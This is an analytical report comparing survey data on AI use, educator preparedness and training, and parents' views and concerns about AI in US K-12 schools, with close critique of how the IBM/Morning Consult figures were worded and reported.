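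RAND put AI use among teachers at 25% in 2023-24, and a later RAND report found that use by teachers and students had risen by 15 points or more within one to two years. K-12 Dive reported that the share of students using AI for homework rose between May and December 2025, from 30% to 46% in middle schools and from 49% to 63% in high schools. The data came from RAND's nationally representative youth panel, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). MeriTalk (2026) reported 1,214 respondents, including college students.

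Student use has continued to grow. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same* (Diliberti, 2026) reports that AI use rose fast between 2025 and 2026 among both parents and young people, based on surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 people aged 12 to 18.

In RAND's December 2025 figures, AI use for homework was 17 points higher among high school students than among middle school students. IBM's survey shows no such lead for high school classrooms. The two results are compatible because homework is mostly done outside the classroom, but RAND's figures don't support the idea that AI use is concentrated in middle schools.

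| Source | Period | Who answered | Type of use | Weekly | Any use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | July 2026 | 626 classroom teachers | AI in use in their classroom | 58% | 87% |
| Gallup | March-April 2025 | 2,232 public school teachers | Their own use for work | 32% | 60% |
| Brenan (Gallup) | 2025-26 school year | 1,952 K-12 educators | Their own use of AI tools | – | 59% |
| GovTech (Center for Democracy and Technology) | 2024-25 school year | Teachers | Their own use of AI | – | 85% |
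| RAND | 2023-24 school year | English, maths and science teachers | Their own use for planning or teaching | – | 25% |
| K-12 Dive (RAND) | December 2025 | Middle and high school students | Their own use for homework | – | 46% and 63% |

### Why the weekly figures differ

The 58% in IBM's survey is 26 points above Gallup's 32%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The likely explanations are timing, the inclusion of private schools, question wording and how each company found its respondents.

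Gallup's weekly figure is about 15 months older than IBM's, so teachers may use AI more often now, but Gallup's later data suggest this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In summer 2026, within weeks of IBM's survey, only 59% of the people Gallup surveyed had used AI during the school year. To match IBM's figure of 58% weekly users, nearly all of them would have to use it every week, whereas in 2025 only about half of the teachers who used AI did so. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) also reported that educators' use had held steady over the past year.

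People who already used AI may still have started using it more often, which a figure for any use would not show. Gallup could check this by asking about weekly use again. When the surveys were done would also matter more if many teachers in IBM's survey were describing their students' use, which has grown quickly.

Gallup's 2025 survey covered only public schools, while Morning Consult did not say that it excluded private schools, which may well use more AI. Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026) found that private school students were among the most frequent AI users in an October 2025 survey of 3,000 students in grades 7 to 12.

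But there are too few private school teachers to explain the gap. Suppose that one teacher in eight worked in a private school and that all of them used AI every week. If 32% of public school teachers did the same, the overall figure would be:

(1/8 × 100) + (7/8 × 32) = 40.5%

That extreme case accounts for less than nine of the 26 points. Morning Consult could measure the real effect if it recorded what type of school each teacher worked in.

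Gallup asked teachers about their own work, while IBM's survey asked about the classroom, where students may be the ones using AI. Gallup also asked about specific tasks, and TechSpot's *Majority of US teachers now use AI tools* reported that Gallup's 32% refers to weekly use across nine common teaching tasks. If a teacher's students use a chatbot every week but the teacher never uses one to prepare a lesson, IBM's survey could record weekly use and Gallup's could record none.

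IBM's survey offers some evidence that this happened. It put the question about uses in teaching to 358 people. They were most plausibly the classroom teachers who had used AI for teaching, which would be 57% of the 626 teachers. Yet 87% of teachers said that AI was in use in their classroom at least occasionally. About 30% of teachers would then have AI in their classroom without ever having taught with it themselves, presumably because their students use it. Wording is therefore the best supported of the four explanations, though this depends on a guess about who the 358 people were.

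Morning Consult could test that guess with its existing data by comparing how often teachers reported classroom use with whether they had used AI for teaching. If weekly use were common among teachers who had never taught with AI, much of it would have to come from students or school-provided software.

A survey's sample can affect how much AI use it finds. Online panels may tilt towards people who like new software, and a sample drawn from better-off schools would tend to show more AI use. RAND found in 2023-24 that teachers in higher-poverty schools were less likely to use it. TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, polled 11,500 school staff around the world, and 80% said they had used generative AI in their classrooms, according to THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026). This is an extreme example of how a particular audience can affect a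 result, because teachers who look for ready-made materials online have an obvious use for software that writes them.

IBM's sample may not be so unusual. If 94% of its educators had tried AI and 62% of those had used it for teaching, then about 58% of the whole sample had used it for teaching, which is very close to Gallup's 59% and 60%. However, half of the AI users in IBM's survey also reported "professional or work-related use". Some of them had presumably not used AI for teaching, and Gallup might have counted them as users. In that case, the comparable rate in IBM's sample would be higher than Gallup's, but the published figures don't show by how much.

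The data published so far are not enough for anyone outside the company to isolate the effect of the sample. The most direct test would be to ask IBM's exact question of a probability panel of teachers, such as RAND's, during term time. If close to 58% again reported weekly use, the opt-in sample would be an unlikely cause of the gap with Gallup's figure.

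## How well prepared are educators to teach about AI?

Morning Consult wrote in its summary that 83% of educators are confident that they are prepared to teach AI literacy. But it had asked separately whether educators felt prepared and whether they felt confident, and the answers differed. Both questions were about "supporting" AI literacy in the respondent's role, which includes work other than teaching, such as choosing a course or writing a policy.

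| Answer | Prepared to support AI literacy | Confident in supporting students' AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Very | 31% ("confident and have the resources I need") | 27% ("well-equipped to support AI literacy now") |
| Somewhat | 52% ("some knowledge but could use more support") | 51% ("could get by but have gaps to fill") |
| Not very | 14% ("limited knowledge or resources") | 17% ("would need significant support or training") |
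| Not at all | about 3% ("wouldn't know where to start") | 5% ("wouldn't know where to begin") |

The 83% combines the two most favourable answers. Nearly two-thirds of that group said they were only somewhat prepared and could use more support. Above the chart, Morning Consult emphasised that "only 31%" feel very prepared.

On confidence, 78% of educators chose one of the top two answers. Chance is unlikely to explain the 5-point difference between the confidence and preparedness questions. Even if separate groups had answered them, the margin of error for the difference would be ±3.4 points, and the same people answered both. The wording may explain the difference, since an educator who knows a little about AI and wants a lot of training could honestly answer "somewhat prepared" to one question and "not very confident" to the other.

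The answer "very prepared" requires both confidence and resources, so a confident educator with no lesson materials doesn't fit any of the answers well. In another question, 37% of educators said they were very familiar with AI, which the survey defined as being able to explain AI concepts to someone else. That is 10 points more than the share who feel very confident about supporting students, so some educators seem to think they understand AI but lack what they need to teach it.

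Among middle school educators, 86% were at least somewhat confident, as were 82% of high school educators. Morning Consult did not publish the elementary figure. If elementary educators make up about 44% of the weighted sample, as responses to the familiarity question suggest, about 70% of them feel at least somewhat confident and about 17% feel very confident. These estimates could be off by about three points, not counting sampling error.

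School leaders (91%) and district leaders (90%) were more likely than classroom teachers (81%) to feel at least somewhat prepared. The number of leaders surveyed is unknown, but a 10-point gap would exceed the margin of error if the survey included at least about 40 school leaders. Each group answered about its own job, so the gap doesn't show that leaders know more about AI. A superintendent can support AI literacy by approving a course, while a teacher has to answer students' questions in class. IBM's fellowship is partly for leaders, so some of its training will go to the people who already feel best prepared.

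### How much training educators have had

Morning Consult asked educators to choose the most extensive training on AI that they had received.

| Most extensive training | All educators | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive (multi-day programme, certification or coursework) | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Some (workshop, webinar or short module) | 41% | 47% | 47% |
| Informal or self-directed learning only | 28% | 24% | 18% |
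| None of any kind | 11% | about 3% | 6% |

So 61% had received some formal training, although a single one-hour webinar would count. The same estimate suggests that about 11% of elementary educators had received extensive training and about 20% had no training or learning of any kind. Elementary teachers also reported the least AI use, so districts may have trained the staff who seemed to need it most.

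At least 22% of educators feel at least somewhat prepared without any formal training, since 83% feel that prepared and only 61% have had training. Similarly, at least 11% feel very prepared without extensive training. The true shares are probably higher, because some people with training presumably still feel unprepared. Morning Consult could calculate the exact shares by comparing each person's two answers, but it did not publish that comparison.

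Among educators who had received training, 31% said their school, district or institution had provided it, 11% had found it themselves and 58% reported a mix of both. This question had 666 respondents, close to the number who had attended a workshop or more, so it seems to exclude those who had only taught themselves. That helps to explain why so few said they had found their training on their own. About 54% of all educators had received at least some training from their employer (89% of the 61% with training).

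In other surveys, a similar share of educators had no formal AI training, but a smaller share had thorough training. *What's Holding Educators Back From Adopting AI?* (Prothero, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of teachers, principals and district leaders by Education Week's research centre. In that survey, 44% had received no professional development on using AI in their work, 29% had received it once, 19% more than once and 8% on an ongoing basis. aiEDU's catalogue includes a June 2026 survey of 296 K-12 educators by Instructure, which makes the classroom software Canvas. In that survey, 45% had no formal AI training and 8% had what Instructure called comprehensive training. IBM's comparable figures are 39% and 20%.

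The share with no formal training may be lower in IBM's survey than in Education Week's partly because training has spread since October, as Education Week's later surveys suggest. The gap in thorough training is harder to interpret because "extensive", "ongoing" and "comprehensive" are different standards. For example, someone who took a two-day course in 2024 would meet IBM's standard but not Education Week's.

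*Emerging Patterns of GenAI Use in K-12 Science and Mathematics Education* (2025) reported a much lower figure than IBM's 54%. In its nationally representative survey of public school maths and science teachers in spring 2025, only 22% had received any district training on generative AI, while 75% wanted training on the basics of the tools. The survey is more than a year older than IBM's and leaves out school leaders, but those differences may not explain the whole gap. IBM's question covered AI of any kind, and included training from a school or other institution as well as a district. People interested in AI may also have been more likely to end up in IBM's sample.

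### Barriers and job expectations

Educators could choose up to three barriers to supporting AI literacy.

| Barrier | All educators | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of training or professional development | 42% | 42% | 41% |
| Lack of curriculum or teaching materials | 34% | 36% | 34% |
| Concerns or pushback from parents | 31% | 32% | 28% |
| Limited time or competing priorities | 31% | 40% | 31% |
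| Unclear or absent policies on AI use | 30% | 31% | 23% |
| Lack of funding or resources | 29% | 32% | 33% |
| Limited technical support | 26% | 33% | 33% |
| No significant barriers | 6% | 3% | 4% |

Educators could choose at most three barriers, so these percentages show which problems they put first, and a low figure doesn't mean a problem is rare. Lack of training was the most common choice at 42%, but the next five barriers are within 5 points of one another. A district that trained its staff would still have many who lack materials or time.

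Groups with less training are also no more likely to cite a lack of it. High school educators are probably more than twice as likely as elementary educators to have had extensive training, yet 41% of high school educators cited lack of training, compared with 42% overall. Educators who use AI more in class may want to know more about it. If so, the 42% is a better measure of demand for training than of who lacks it.

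Many educators also work in jobs that don't require them to learn about AI. In the survey, 24% said developing AI-related knowledge or skills was a formal expectation of their role, for example in their job requirements or evaluation. Another 33% said their employer informally encouraged it, 35% said it was neither expected nor discouraged, and 8% said it was discouraged or restricted. The formal expectation was most common in middle schools, at 37%, compared with 26% in high schools. Middle school educators were also the most likely to name limited time as a barrier. Perhaps some of their employers added AI to the job without removing other duties, though we can't tell from the survey whether the same people gave both answers.

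### Where educators learn about AI

Social media was the most common source of information about AI in education, chosen by 39% of educators. Friends or family followed at 31%, then professional development (30%), conferences and industry events (28%), communications from their school or district (28%), colleagues or professional networks (27%) and academic or research publications (25%). Only 15% chose technology companies, and 11% chose government or policy organisations.

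In the survey, 39% of educators said they learn about AI through social media, though Education Week reported that they learn about it "mostly" that way (Vilcarino (2026), in *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?*). Respondents could select as many sources as they liked, and chose nearly three on average. The survey also split professional sources into several options but listed social media as one. The share who chose at least one of professional development, conferences, district communications and colleagues may well be higher than 39%, but Morning Consult didn't publish it.

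"Social media" could mean a video from someone selling a course or a group where maths teachers exchange lesson plans. Middle school educators used it more than high school educators (47% versus 35%), a larger difference than chance would normally produce. Middle school educators were also slightly more confident, so getting information this way evidently doesn't leave people feeling unprepared, though they may not be well informed.

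Justina Nixon-Saintil of IBM told Vilcarino that many educators find training outside both the school system and "credentialed or certified companies", which is an argument for courses like IBM's own. The survey only partly supports her remark, because it shows that most trained educators had found some of their training themselves, but not whether they found it at a company such as IBM, at a university or on YouTube.

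### What self-reported preparedness is worth

Michael Rubin, the principal of Uxbridge High School in Massachusetts, was "a little surprised" by how many educators said they felt ready to teach about AI. He told Vilcarino that there is no consensus on how schools should bring AI into their teaching, and compared the task to flying a plane that is still being built. Vilcarino had described the 83% as confidence in teaching about AI and presented it alongside a figure of 66% for parents, but the parents' figure was about their own preparedness to help their children.

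Rubin had reason to be surprised, because people's ratings of their own AI knowledge have little to do with how they perform on tests. The most relevant evidence comes from *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of answers from 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan who had both rated themselves and taken a multiple-choice test in February 2025. For the self-ratings, they marked how far they agreed with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". The test questions described classroom situations. One was about which task suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied.

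Both instruments covered understanding, using and evaluating AI, and its ethics. The correlations between teachers' self-ratings and their scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but would have been close to 1 if teachers judged themselves well. Even at the strongest correlation, self-ratings accounted for less than 6% of the variation in scores.

Zhang and colleagues then grouped teachers with similar patterns. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored lower on the test. Another 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average. Underconfident teachers were therefore at least as common as overconfident ones.

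Previous training did not reliably correct overestimation. Of the 186 people who had already learned something about AI literacy, 75 rated themselves slightly above average but scored around average or below. Zhang and colleagues reported that only this trained group overestimated itself, yet their discussion concluded that training is associated with more balanced self-assessment. The evidence for either claim is weak. Among the 102 without training, 33 showed a similar pattern, with average self-ratings and slightly low scores. A clearer difference is that 30 of the untrained teachers were low on both measures, a combination that did not appear among the trained ones.

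Teachers' confidence with AI may come from using it rather than from knowing about it. Aksit, Akoglu and Aydin (2025), in *Investigating Preservice STEM Teachers' AI Literacy and Self-Efficacy Beliefs*, tested the AI literacy of 180 trainee teachers of science, maths and technology at a university in Istanbul. The trainees scored 13.13 out of 28 on average. All of them had used AI, and 72% used it often or very often. Their confidence correlated at only 0.109 with their test scores, too weak to distinguish from chance, compared with 0.478 for how often they used AI and 0.510 for how interested they were in it. In a statistical model that already included frequency of use, test scores explained almost none of the remaining differences in confidence.

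Their confidence scale included statements such as "AI saves me time", so it partly measured how much people liked AI. Still, the result may plausibly explain IBM's figures. Half of the educators in IBM's survey used AI tools more than a few times a week, and confidence was highest in middle and high schools, where classroom use was also highest. Those educators may feel better prepared because AI is familiar to them, whether or not they know more about it.

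Using AI is also a different skill from teaching about it. Melissa Weatherwax, a learning coach and former teacher, said in an Education Week webinar that teachers often use tools built for schools while their students use whatever they like at home. According to Prothero, Weatherwax believes this is why even teachers who use AI regularly can struggle to teach AI literacy.

Studies of other groups also find that self-ratings are poor substitutes for tests. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) combined three correlations between self-rated and tested AI literacy and found a combined correlation of 0.055, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. All three came from a single research programme, which weakens the evidence. In *GLAT* (2024), scores on a test of AI literacy predicted how well learners did on tasks with a chatbot, but self-rated proficiency with ChatGPT did not.

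Self-ratings can also miss improvement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop helped students manage their use of AI in a science task but barely changed how they rated themselves. A district that judged its training by asking staff how prepared they felt could therefore abandon a course that worked.

None of this proves that the 83% is too high. A correlation shows whether people who rate themselves higher also score higher, but not whether people in general overrate themselves, and no test score corresponds to feeling "somewhat prepared". The studies cast more doubt on comparisons between groups. They give little reason to believe that middle school educators know more about AI than elementary educators, or leaders more than teachers, just because they feel more confident.

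The wording of the question also affects how many educators say they feel unprepared. In IBM's survey, only about 17% felt unprepared to support AI literacy. Power 107's *Survey*, a radio station's report on a study from "ASU" (presumably Arizona State University), put the share of K-12 educators who feel unready to guide students' responsible use of AI at 39%. Guiding students' use is a more specific task than supporting AI literacy, and people may find it easier to feel prepared for something vague.

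### What a better measure would involve

*Development of an AI literacy assessment for non-technical individuals* describes a 25-question test that its developers checked on 186 American teachers and trainee teachers. Adding even five or six such questions to a survey like IBM's would show whether the educators who feel very prepared know more about AI than the rest.

Open questions can reveal misunderstandings that ratings miss. *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026) asked 132 teachers to explain what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and answering. Of these, 21.5% thought it mainly looked up information on the internet or in a database. Some chatbots do search the web, but a teacher who thinks every answer comes from a stored document will find it hard to explain to a class why chatbots make things up. The sample was small and mostly from one province,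 so it doesn't show how common the mistake is in American schools.

A teacher can pass a knowledge test and still teach badly. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what people did after training. They ran an online course for college staff, designed to take about four hours a week for nine weeks, which would easily count as extensive training in IBM's survey. Halfway through, 87 participants built 214 chatbots for their own work, and the researchers examined the instructions participants wrote and the conversations that followed.

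All the participants who wrote their own instructions told the chatbot what to do, but far fewer dealt with what could go wrong. Of 187 sets of instructions, 9.6% mentioned that a chatbot may invent facts and 1.6% mentioned confidentiality. People repeatedly tested and improved only 14% of the chatbots. Their tests missed 74% of the ways users later tried to misuse the chatbots. Leaving out an instruction doesn't prove that someone was unaware of the risk, and college staff may differ from school staff. But Xiao and colleagues found gaps that a question about confidence would not have revealed.

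Training can still help. *Fostering AI literacy in education* studied 60 secondary school teachers, some of whom took a hands-on course while others served as a comparison group. The trained teachers improved significantly in their general knowledge of AI and their ability to tell it apart from other technology.

### Guidance, training and confidence

Feeling prepared is also different from having guidance. Ash and Senseman reported that in Gallup's 2026 survey, 18% of public school teachers had received a written policy or other official guidance on using AI tools in their work. Another 48% had received only informal guidance, such as conversations or shared norms, and 34% had received none.

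Even the 18% figure overstates how much guidance teachers have, because Gallup asked about ten tasks and counted any teacher with formal guidance on at least one. For each task, the share was below 10%. The share with no guidance of any kind was 47% for making assignments and other class materials, 58% for grading and feedback, and 69% for one-on-one teaching or tutoring. According to Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* (2026), it was 71% for getting feedback or coaching on their own teaching.

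Earlier surveys also found few written rules. *Emerging Patterns of GenAI Use in K-12 Science and Mathematics Education* reported that 5% of the maths and science teachers surveyed in spring 2025 said their district had formal guidelines on generative AI. Prothero reported that 13% of respondents to Education Week's October 2025 survey said their district had an AI policy and had made it clear to both teachers and students.

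Feeling prepared, as 83% of educators do, is different from having formal guidance, which only 18% of teachers have. Guidance sets out what a teacher's employer allows or expects, training is meant to give teachers knowledge and skills, and confidence is how they feel about their own ability. For example, a teacher in New York City now has written rules on AI but may feel confident without ever having attended a workshop on it, while another teacher could have a certificate in AI and work in a district with no policy.

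Gallup also asked about teachers' own work, such as preparing lessons and grading. A policy on those tasks wouldn't help much with teaching how chatbots work or why they make mistakes. Ash and Senseman found that most teachers who had guidance on a task said it neither encouraged nor discouraged the use of AI. Exceptions included guidance on making student materials, which 69% of teachers with formal guidance and 51% of those with informal guidance said encouraged them to use AI.

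A lack of rules doesn't seem to be most educators' main complaint. Although 82% of teachers in Gallup's survey had no formal guidance, only 30% of educators in IBM's survey named unclear or absent policies as one of their three biggest barriers. Some teachers may prefer to decide for themselves, and others may need a lesson plan more urgently than a policy.

Teachers in poorer schools tend to get less guidance and training on AI. Gallup found that 59% of teachers in the wealthiest schools had some guidance on using AI to make worksheets and assignments, compared with 49% in the schools with the most low-income students. K-12 Dive reported that RAND found a similar gap in teacher training between districts and did not expect it to close soon. Morning Consult published no results by school income, so its national figure of 83% could hide a similar gap.

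## What do parents know, fear and want?

The opening summary of Morning Consult's report contrasts the 83% of educators who feel prepared to support AI literacy with a figure of 66% for parents. Both numbers appear under a heading about the "preparedness gap" between how educators see themselves and how parents see them, so readers could easily conclude that 66% of parents trust educators to teach about AI.

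Education Week came to that conclusion. Vilcarino wrote that 66% of parents "feel confident that educators can tackle the topic". Education Week printed a correction a day later, but it was about something else. The mistake may not have begun with Education Week, since Vilcarino also reported that IBM's Justina Nixon-Saintil saw a gap between what educators think they can do and what parents believe is possible. IBM left the comparison out of its press release.

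The 66% figure reflects how parents rate themselves. Morning Consult asked them, "How prepared do you feel to support your child(ren)'s learning about AI?" It asked separately how well equipped their child's school is to teach students about AI.

| Answer | Educators on themselves | Parents on themselves | Parents on their child's school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 31% | 22% | 19% |
| Somewhat | 52% | 44% | 35% |
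| Not very | 14% | 23% | 21% |
| Not at all | about 3% | 11% | 11% |
| Unsure | – | – | 14% |
| Top-two share | 83% | 66% | 54% |

With the correct figure for schools, 54%, the claimed gap widens from 17 points to 29. Some of the gap comes from parents who were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 63% were positive (54 out of every 86), which narrows the gap to 20 points.

In both versions, educators rated their own ability to do their jobs while parents rated a whole school, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A school with one good computer science teacher might seem well equipped to parents while most of its staff feel unprepared. A fairer comparison uses an identically worded question that both groups answered about how well the US education system is adapting to AI. On that question, 76% of educators and 57% of parents chose one of the two favourable answers, a gap of 19 points.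 Educators do seem to think better of schools than parents do, by nearly the same margin as the mistaken figure suggested.

Another poll produced a result close to the 54%. In February 2026 the polling company Echelon Insights surveyed 1,511 public school parents for the National Parents Union, a non-profit that campaigns for parents to have more influence over schools. According to the National Parents Union (2026), 58% thought their child's school was definitely or probably preparing them for a future in which AI could affect jobs, and 13% were unsure. Both polls used online samples that were probably not random, so their results could share the same bias.

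Of the parents who had tried AI, 35% had used it to support their child's education. That is about 30% of all parents, so at least 36% of parents feel prepared to help a child learn about AI but have not used it for the child's schooling. They may still be able to help, since a parent can explain why chatbots make mistakes without using one.

### What parents know about school guidance

In the survey, 20% of parents said they clearly understood the guidance their child receives on using AI at school. Another 27% had some idea, 26% knew very little and 27% had no idea "what guidance, if any" their child was getting. The last two groups make up the 53% that Morning Consult highlighted. Parents of middle and high school students were slightly more likely to report a clear understanding, at 23% in each group.

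IBM described this as parents not understanding the guidance their children receive, which assumes the children receive some. If a school has issued no guidance, a parent who answers "very little" may be well informed. Morning Consult could have avoided this problem by first asking parents whether the school had provided any guidance.

Echelon Insights asked something closer to that in February, and 37% of parents said their child's school had provided information about its AI policies that school year, while 47% said it had not and 15% were unsure. The two results are reasonably consistent, since many parents have received no information about a policy, and some who received it may not have read it closely.

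Schools look better in a later Echelon poll, but its question covered phones as well as AI. The poll asked 1,527 public school parents between 28 May and 1 June to grade their child's school. The National Parents Union (2026) reported that 64% gave an A or B for communicating clear policies on "technology and AI usage", the lowest share of As and Bs among the nine things parents graded. Parents know the phone rules well, and in February only 4% were unsure of their school's phone policy. A parent could give an A for a clear phone ban at a school that has never mentioned AI.

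Schools are a minor source of information for parents about AI in education. Morning Consult found that 52% of parents get it from social media and 41% from friends or family. About as many get it from school or district communications (20%) as from technology companies (21%).

### A say in how schools use AI

In IBM's survey, 77% of parents and 75% of educators agreed that parents should have a say in how AI is used in their child's classroom. Both figures combine "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree", and Morning Consult did not publish the split.

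People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, especially ones as mild as this. The February poll is a useful check because parents could decline involvement. In that poll, 40% wanted to be involved in decisions about AI at their child's school and felt informed enough, 39% wanted to be involved but needed more information, and 16% preferred to leave it to the school. In total, 79% wanted to be involved, which is almost the same as IBM's figure. Only 30% said the school had asked parents for their views.

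Morning Consult went further and called having a say parents' "top priority". Parents had rated five statements, and the other four described possible benefits of AI, such as personalised learning (67%) and preparation for careers (65%). The result shows that more parents want a say than believe in any of those benefits, but not how much they care about having one. When Echelon asked in the summer what schools should focus on next year, 84% said that asking parents for input on policies, programmes and budgets was important, but only 34% put it among the most important things, compared with 73% for supporting students' academic needs.

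It is also unclear what "a say" would involve. *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes a Massachusetts high school whose principal held a parents' night to explain its AI policy. Some parents would be satisfied with that, while others would want to decide whether their child's class uses a chatbot at all. Educators who support explaining the policy to parents may well object to letting them make that decision, and nearly a third of educators already count pushback from parents among their biggest barriers.

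Morning Consult also asked what would increase parents' confidence in AI at their child's school. Parents could choose as many answers as they liked.

| Would increase confidence | All parents | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear guidelines on appropriate and inappropriate use | 51% | 48% | 48% |
| More openness about when and how classes use AI | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| More research on AI's effect on learning | 47% | 42% | 46% |
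| Better training for teachers | 44% | 46% | 43% |
| Clear school or district rules | 44% | 45% | 48% |
| Stronger protection of student data | 43% | 45% | 49% |
| Oversight by state or local education authorities | 29% | 30% | 29% |
| Oversight by the federal government | 14% | 17% | 14% |

IBM reported the first two as the steps that would most increase confidence. They lead narrowly among all parents, but parents of middle and high school students put openness first. "Clear guidelines" and "clear rules" are also hard to tell apart. If many parents chose only one of them, the share who want some kind of written standard is well above 51%.

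The figure for openness probably understates how many parents want it. When Echelon asked directly, 88% said schools should tell parents if their child will be using AI, and 84% said schools should disclose how staff use it. A parent might think schools have a basic duty to disclose AI use without feeling more confident about AI as a result.

Protecting student data matters more to parents of high school students than to other parents, and the gap is wider than the table shows. The 43% for all parents includes parents of high school students, who make up about half the sample. Among other parents the figure is roughly 37%, which is 12 points lower than among parents of high school students, and chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

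### What parents would allow

Parents also chose the school tasks they would be comfortable with their child using AI for. The most common choice was researching a school project (42%), followed by tutoring or homework help (41%), practising concepts from class (41%), getting feedback on writing (39%), creative projects (38%) and support for diverse learning needs (38%). Summarising long readings or videos was the least common, at 29%. Only 9% of parents were not comfortable with any school task.

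No more than half of parents accepted any single task, though. Those who accepted at least one chose about three of the seven on average, so most parents would permit some uses and not others. A school that relied on the 9% figure when introducing AI tutoring might get more complaints than it expected.

The 9% is also much lower than the 28% of parents who said AI does not belong in K-12 education at this time, so at least 19% of parents seem to hold that view and still accept at least one task. The wording of the questions may explain this. Morning Consult told parents of young children to choose tasks they would accept "at the appropriate age", which could be years away, while the 28% answered about the present. Parents may also be happy for a teenager to use a chatbot for homework but not want one in the classroom.

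Polls that ask about bans give a very different impression. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* reported that 75% of parents supported a pause and 25% opposed it, with no share listed as unsure. Terry (2026), in *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools*, reported that 56% want schools to block students' use of AI completely and another quarter want less of it.

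EdSurge's *Survey: Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School* (2026) reports on the National Parents Union's September poll of 1,528 parents. In the poll, 77% wanted schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively, and 71% supported banning students from using AI chatbots throughout the school day. Those shares add up to 148%, so at least 48% of parents must have supported both.

| Source | What parents supported or thought | Share |
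|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, July | Not comfortable with AI for any school task | 9% |
| Morning Consult, July | AI does not belong in K-12 education at this time | 28% |
| Terry, November | Schools should fully block students' use of AI | 56% |
| EdSurge (National Parents Union), September | Ban students from AI chatbots throughout the school day | 71% |
| Institute for Family Studies, September | Pause AI in schools | 75% |

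Some of the spread may reflect a change of opinion, because New York and Los Angeles restricted students' AI use between IBM's survey and the later polls. But the 19-point difference between the first two rows comes from the same parents in the same interview, so wording matters a great deal.

Campaigners can cite whichever result suits them. National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) states that "Parents don't want bans", citing the 1% who want no screen time for learning. That figure is weak evidence about AI because it covers all screens, and Echelon asked only parents who wanted a daily limit. In the union's own September poll, a majority supported banning chatbots during school hours.

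Parents may want children to learn about AI with limited exposure to it. Holquist (2026), in *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI but Worry About Impacts*, found a similar combination in national survey data from parents of middle and high school students. When Echelon offered parents a middle answer in February, 52% said the potential benefits and downsides of AI in public education were about equal. Another 20% saw more benefits, 18% saw more downsides and 10% were unsure.

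### What parents and educators fear

Morning Consult gave all respondents the same list of ten concerns about AI in education and let them choose up to three. It published the answers of classroom teachers separately from those of other school staff, whom it called administrators.

| Concern | Parents | Classroom teachers | Other school staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students becoming too dependent on AI | 54% | 52% | 37% |
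| Weaker critical thinking | 43% | 36% | 28% |
| Cheating or plagiarism | 40% | 47% | 26% |
| Inaccurate or misleading information | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| Student data privacy and security | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Insufficient teacher training | 14% | 19% | 26% |
| Cost of AI tools | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Lack of clear policies | 10% | 16% | 21% |
| Bias in AI systems | 9% | 17% | 22% |
| Unequal access to AI | 8% | 20% | 20% |
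| No major concerns | 7% | 2% | 4% |

Dependence on AI is the most common concern among parents, teachers and administrators. IBM's press release emphasised that administrators were more likely than teachers to mention training and cost, but left out that administrators also chose dependence most often of the three groups. Parents and teachers chose dependence at nearly the same rate, but parents chose critical thinking more often and teachers chose cheating more often. Both differences are 7 points, a little more than chance would normally produce. Cheating may rank higher for teachers because they have to decide whether a student wrote an essay.

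As with the barriers, respondents could choose no more than three answers, so these percentages show priorities, which makes the groups hard to compare. Someone who chose cost, training and bias could not also choose cheating, however much it worried them.

Other staff also spread their choices unusually evenly, with every concern between 20% and 37%. The group covers many jobs, so this could reflect different worries, such as a budget officer's about cost and a data specialist's about privacy. Careless answers could produce a similar pattern, because members of the group chose about 2.5 concerns each, and random clicking would have given each of the ten concerns about 25%. Morning Consult could investigate by breaking down the group's answers by job.

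Another of the company's claims is that parents' worries are the same whether or not they have used AI. To show this, it compared all 1,029 parents with the 889 who had used AI, but those users make up most of the first group, so the two columns could hardly differ much. The published figures allow a rough estimate for the other 140 parents. For dependence, ignoring the weighting, it is:

(54 × 1,029 − 56 × 889) / 140 = 41%

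By the same method, about 20% of those 140 had no major concerns, compared with 5% of users. Rounding could move either estimate by about seven points, and the group is small. Still, parents who haven't used AI appear less worried than those who have, perhaps because they have thought about it less.

Morning Consult polled 2,002 registered voters between 21 and 24 May 2026 for the Century Foundation, a progressive think tank. Respondents rated six concerns about school technology one at a time, so they could express concern about any number of them. The Century Foundation (2026) reported that at least 80% were concerned about each of the six. The most common concern, at 85%, was students using AI to complete assignments without learning the material, and 60% were very concerned about that.

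The 85% is not directly comparable with the 40% of parents who chose cheating in IBM's survey, because the Century Foundation's figure shows how many people worry at all and IBM's shows what parents worry about most. Only 360 of the voters in the foundation's survey had a child in grades K-12, and the foundation did not publish their views on AI separately, so the 85% does not represent the opinion of parents in particular.

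### Who should take charge

Morning Consult asked parents and educators who should be primarily responsible for preparing students for AI, and who for setting the guidance or "guardrails" on its use.

| Primarily responsible | Parents: preparing students | Educators: preparing students | Parents: setting guardrails | Educators: setting guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School systems | 42% | 46% | 34% | 42% |
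| Parents or guardians | 26% | 18% | 27% | 22% |
| Federal or state government | 8% | 19% | 16% | 23% |
| Shared responsibility | 23% | 15% | 22% | 10% |
| Other | 1% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

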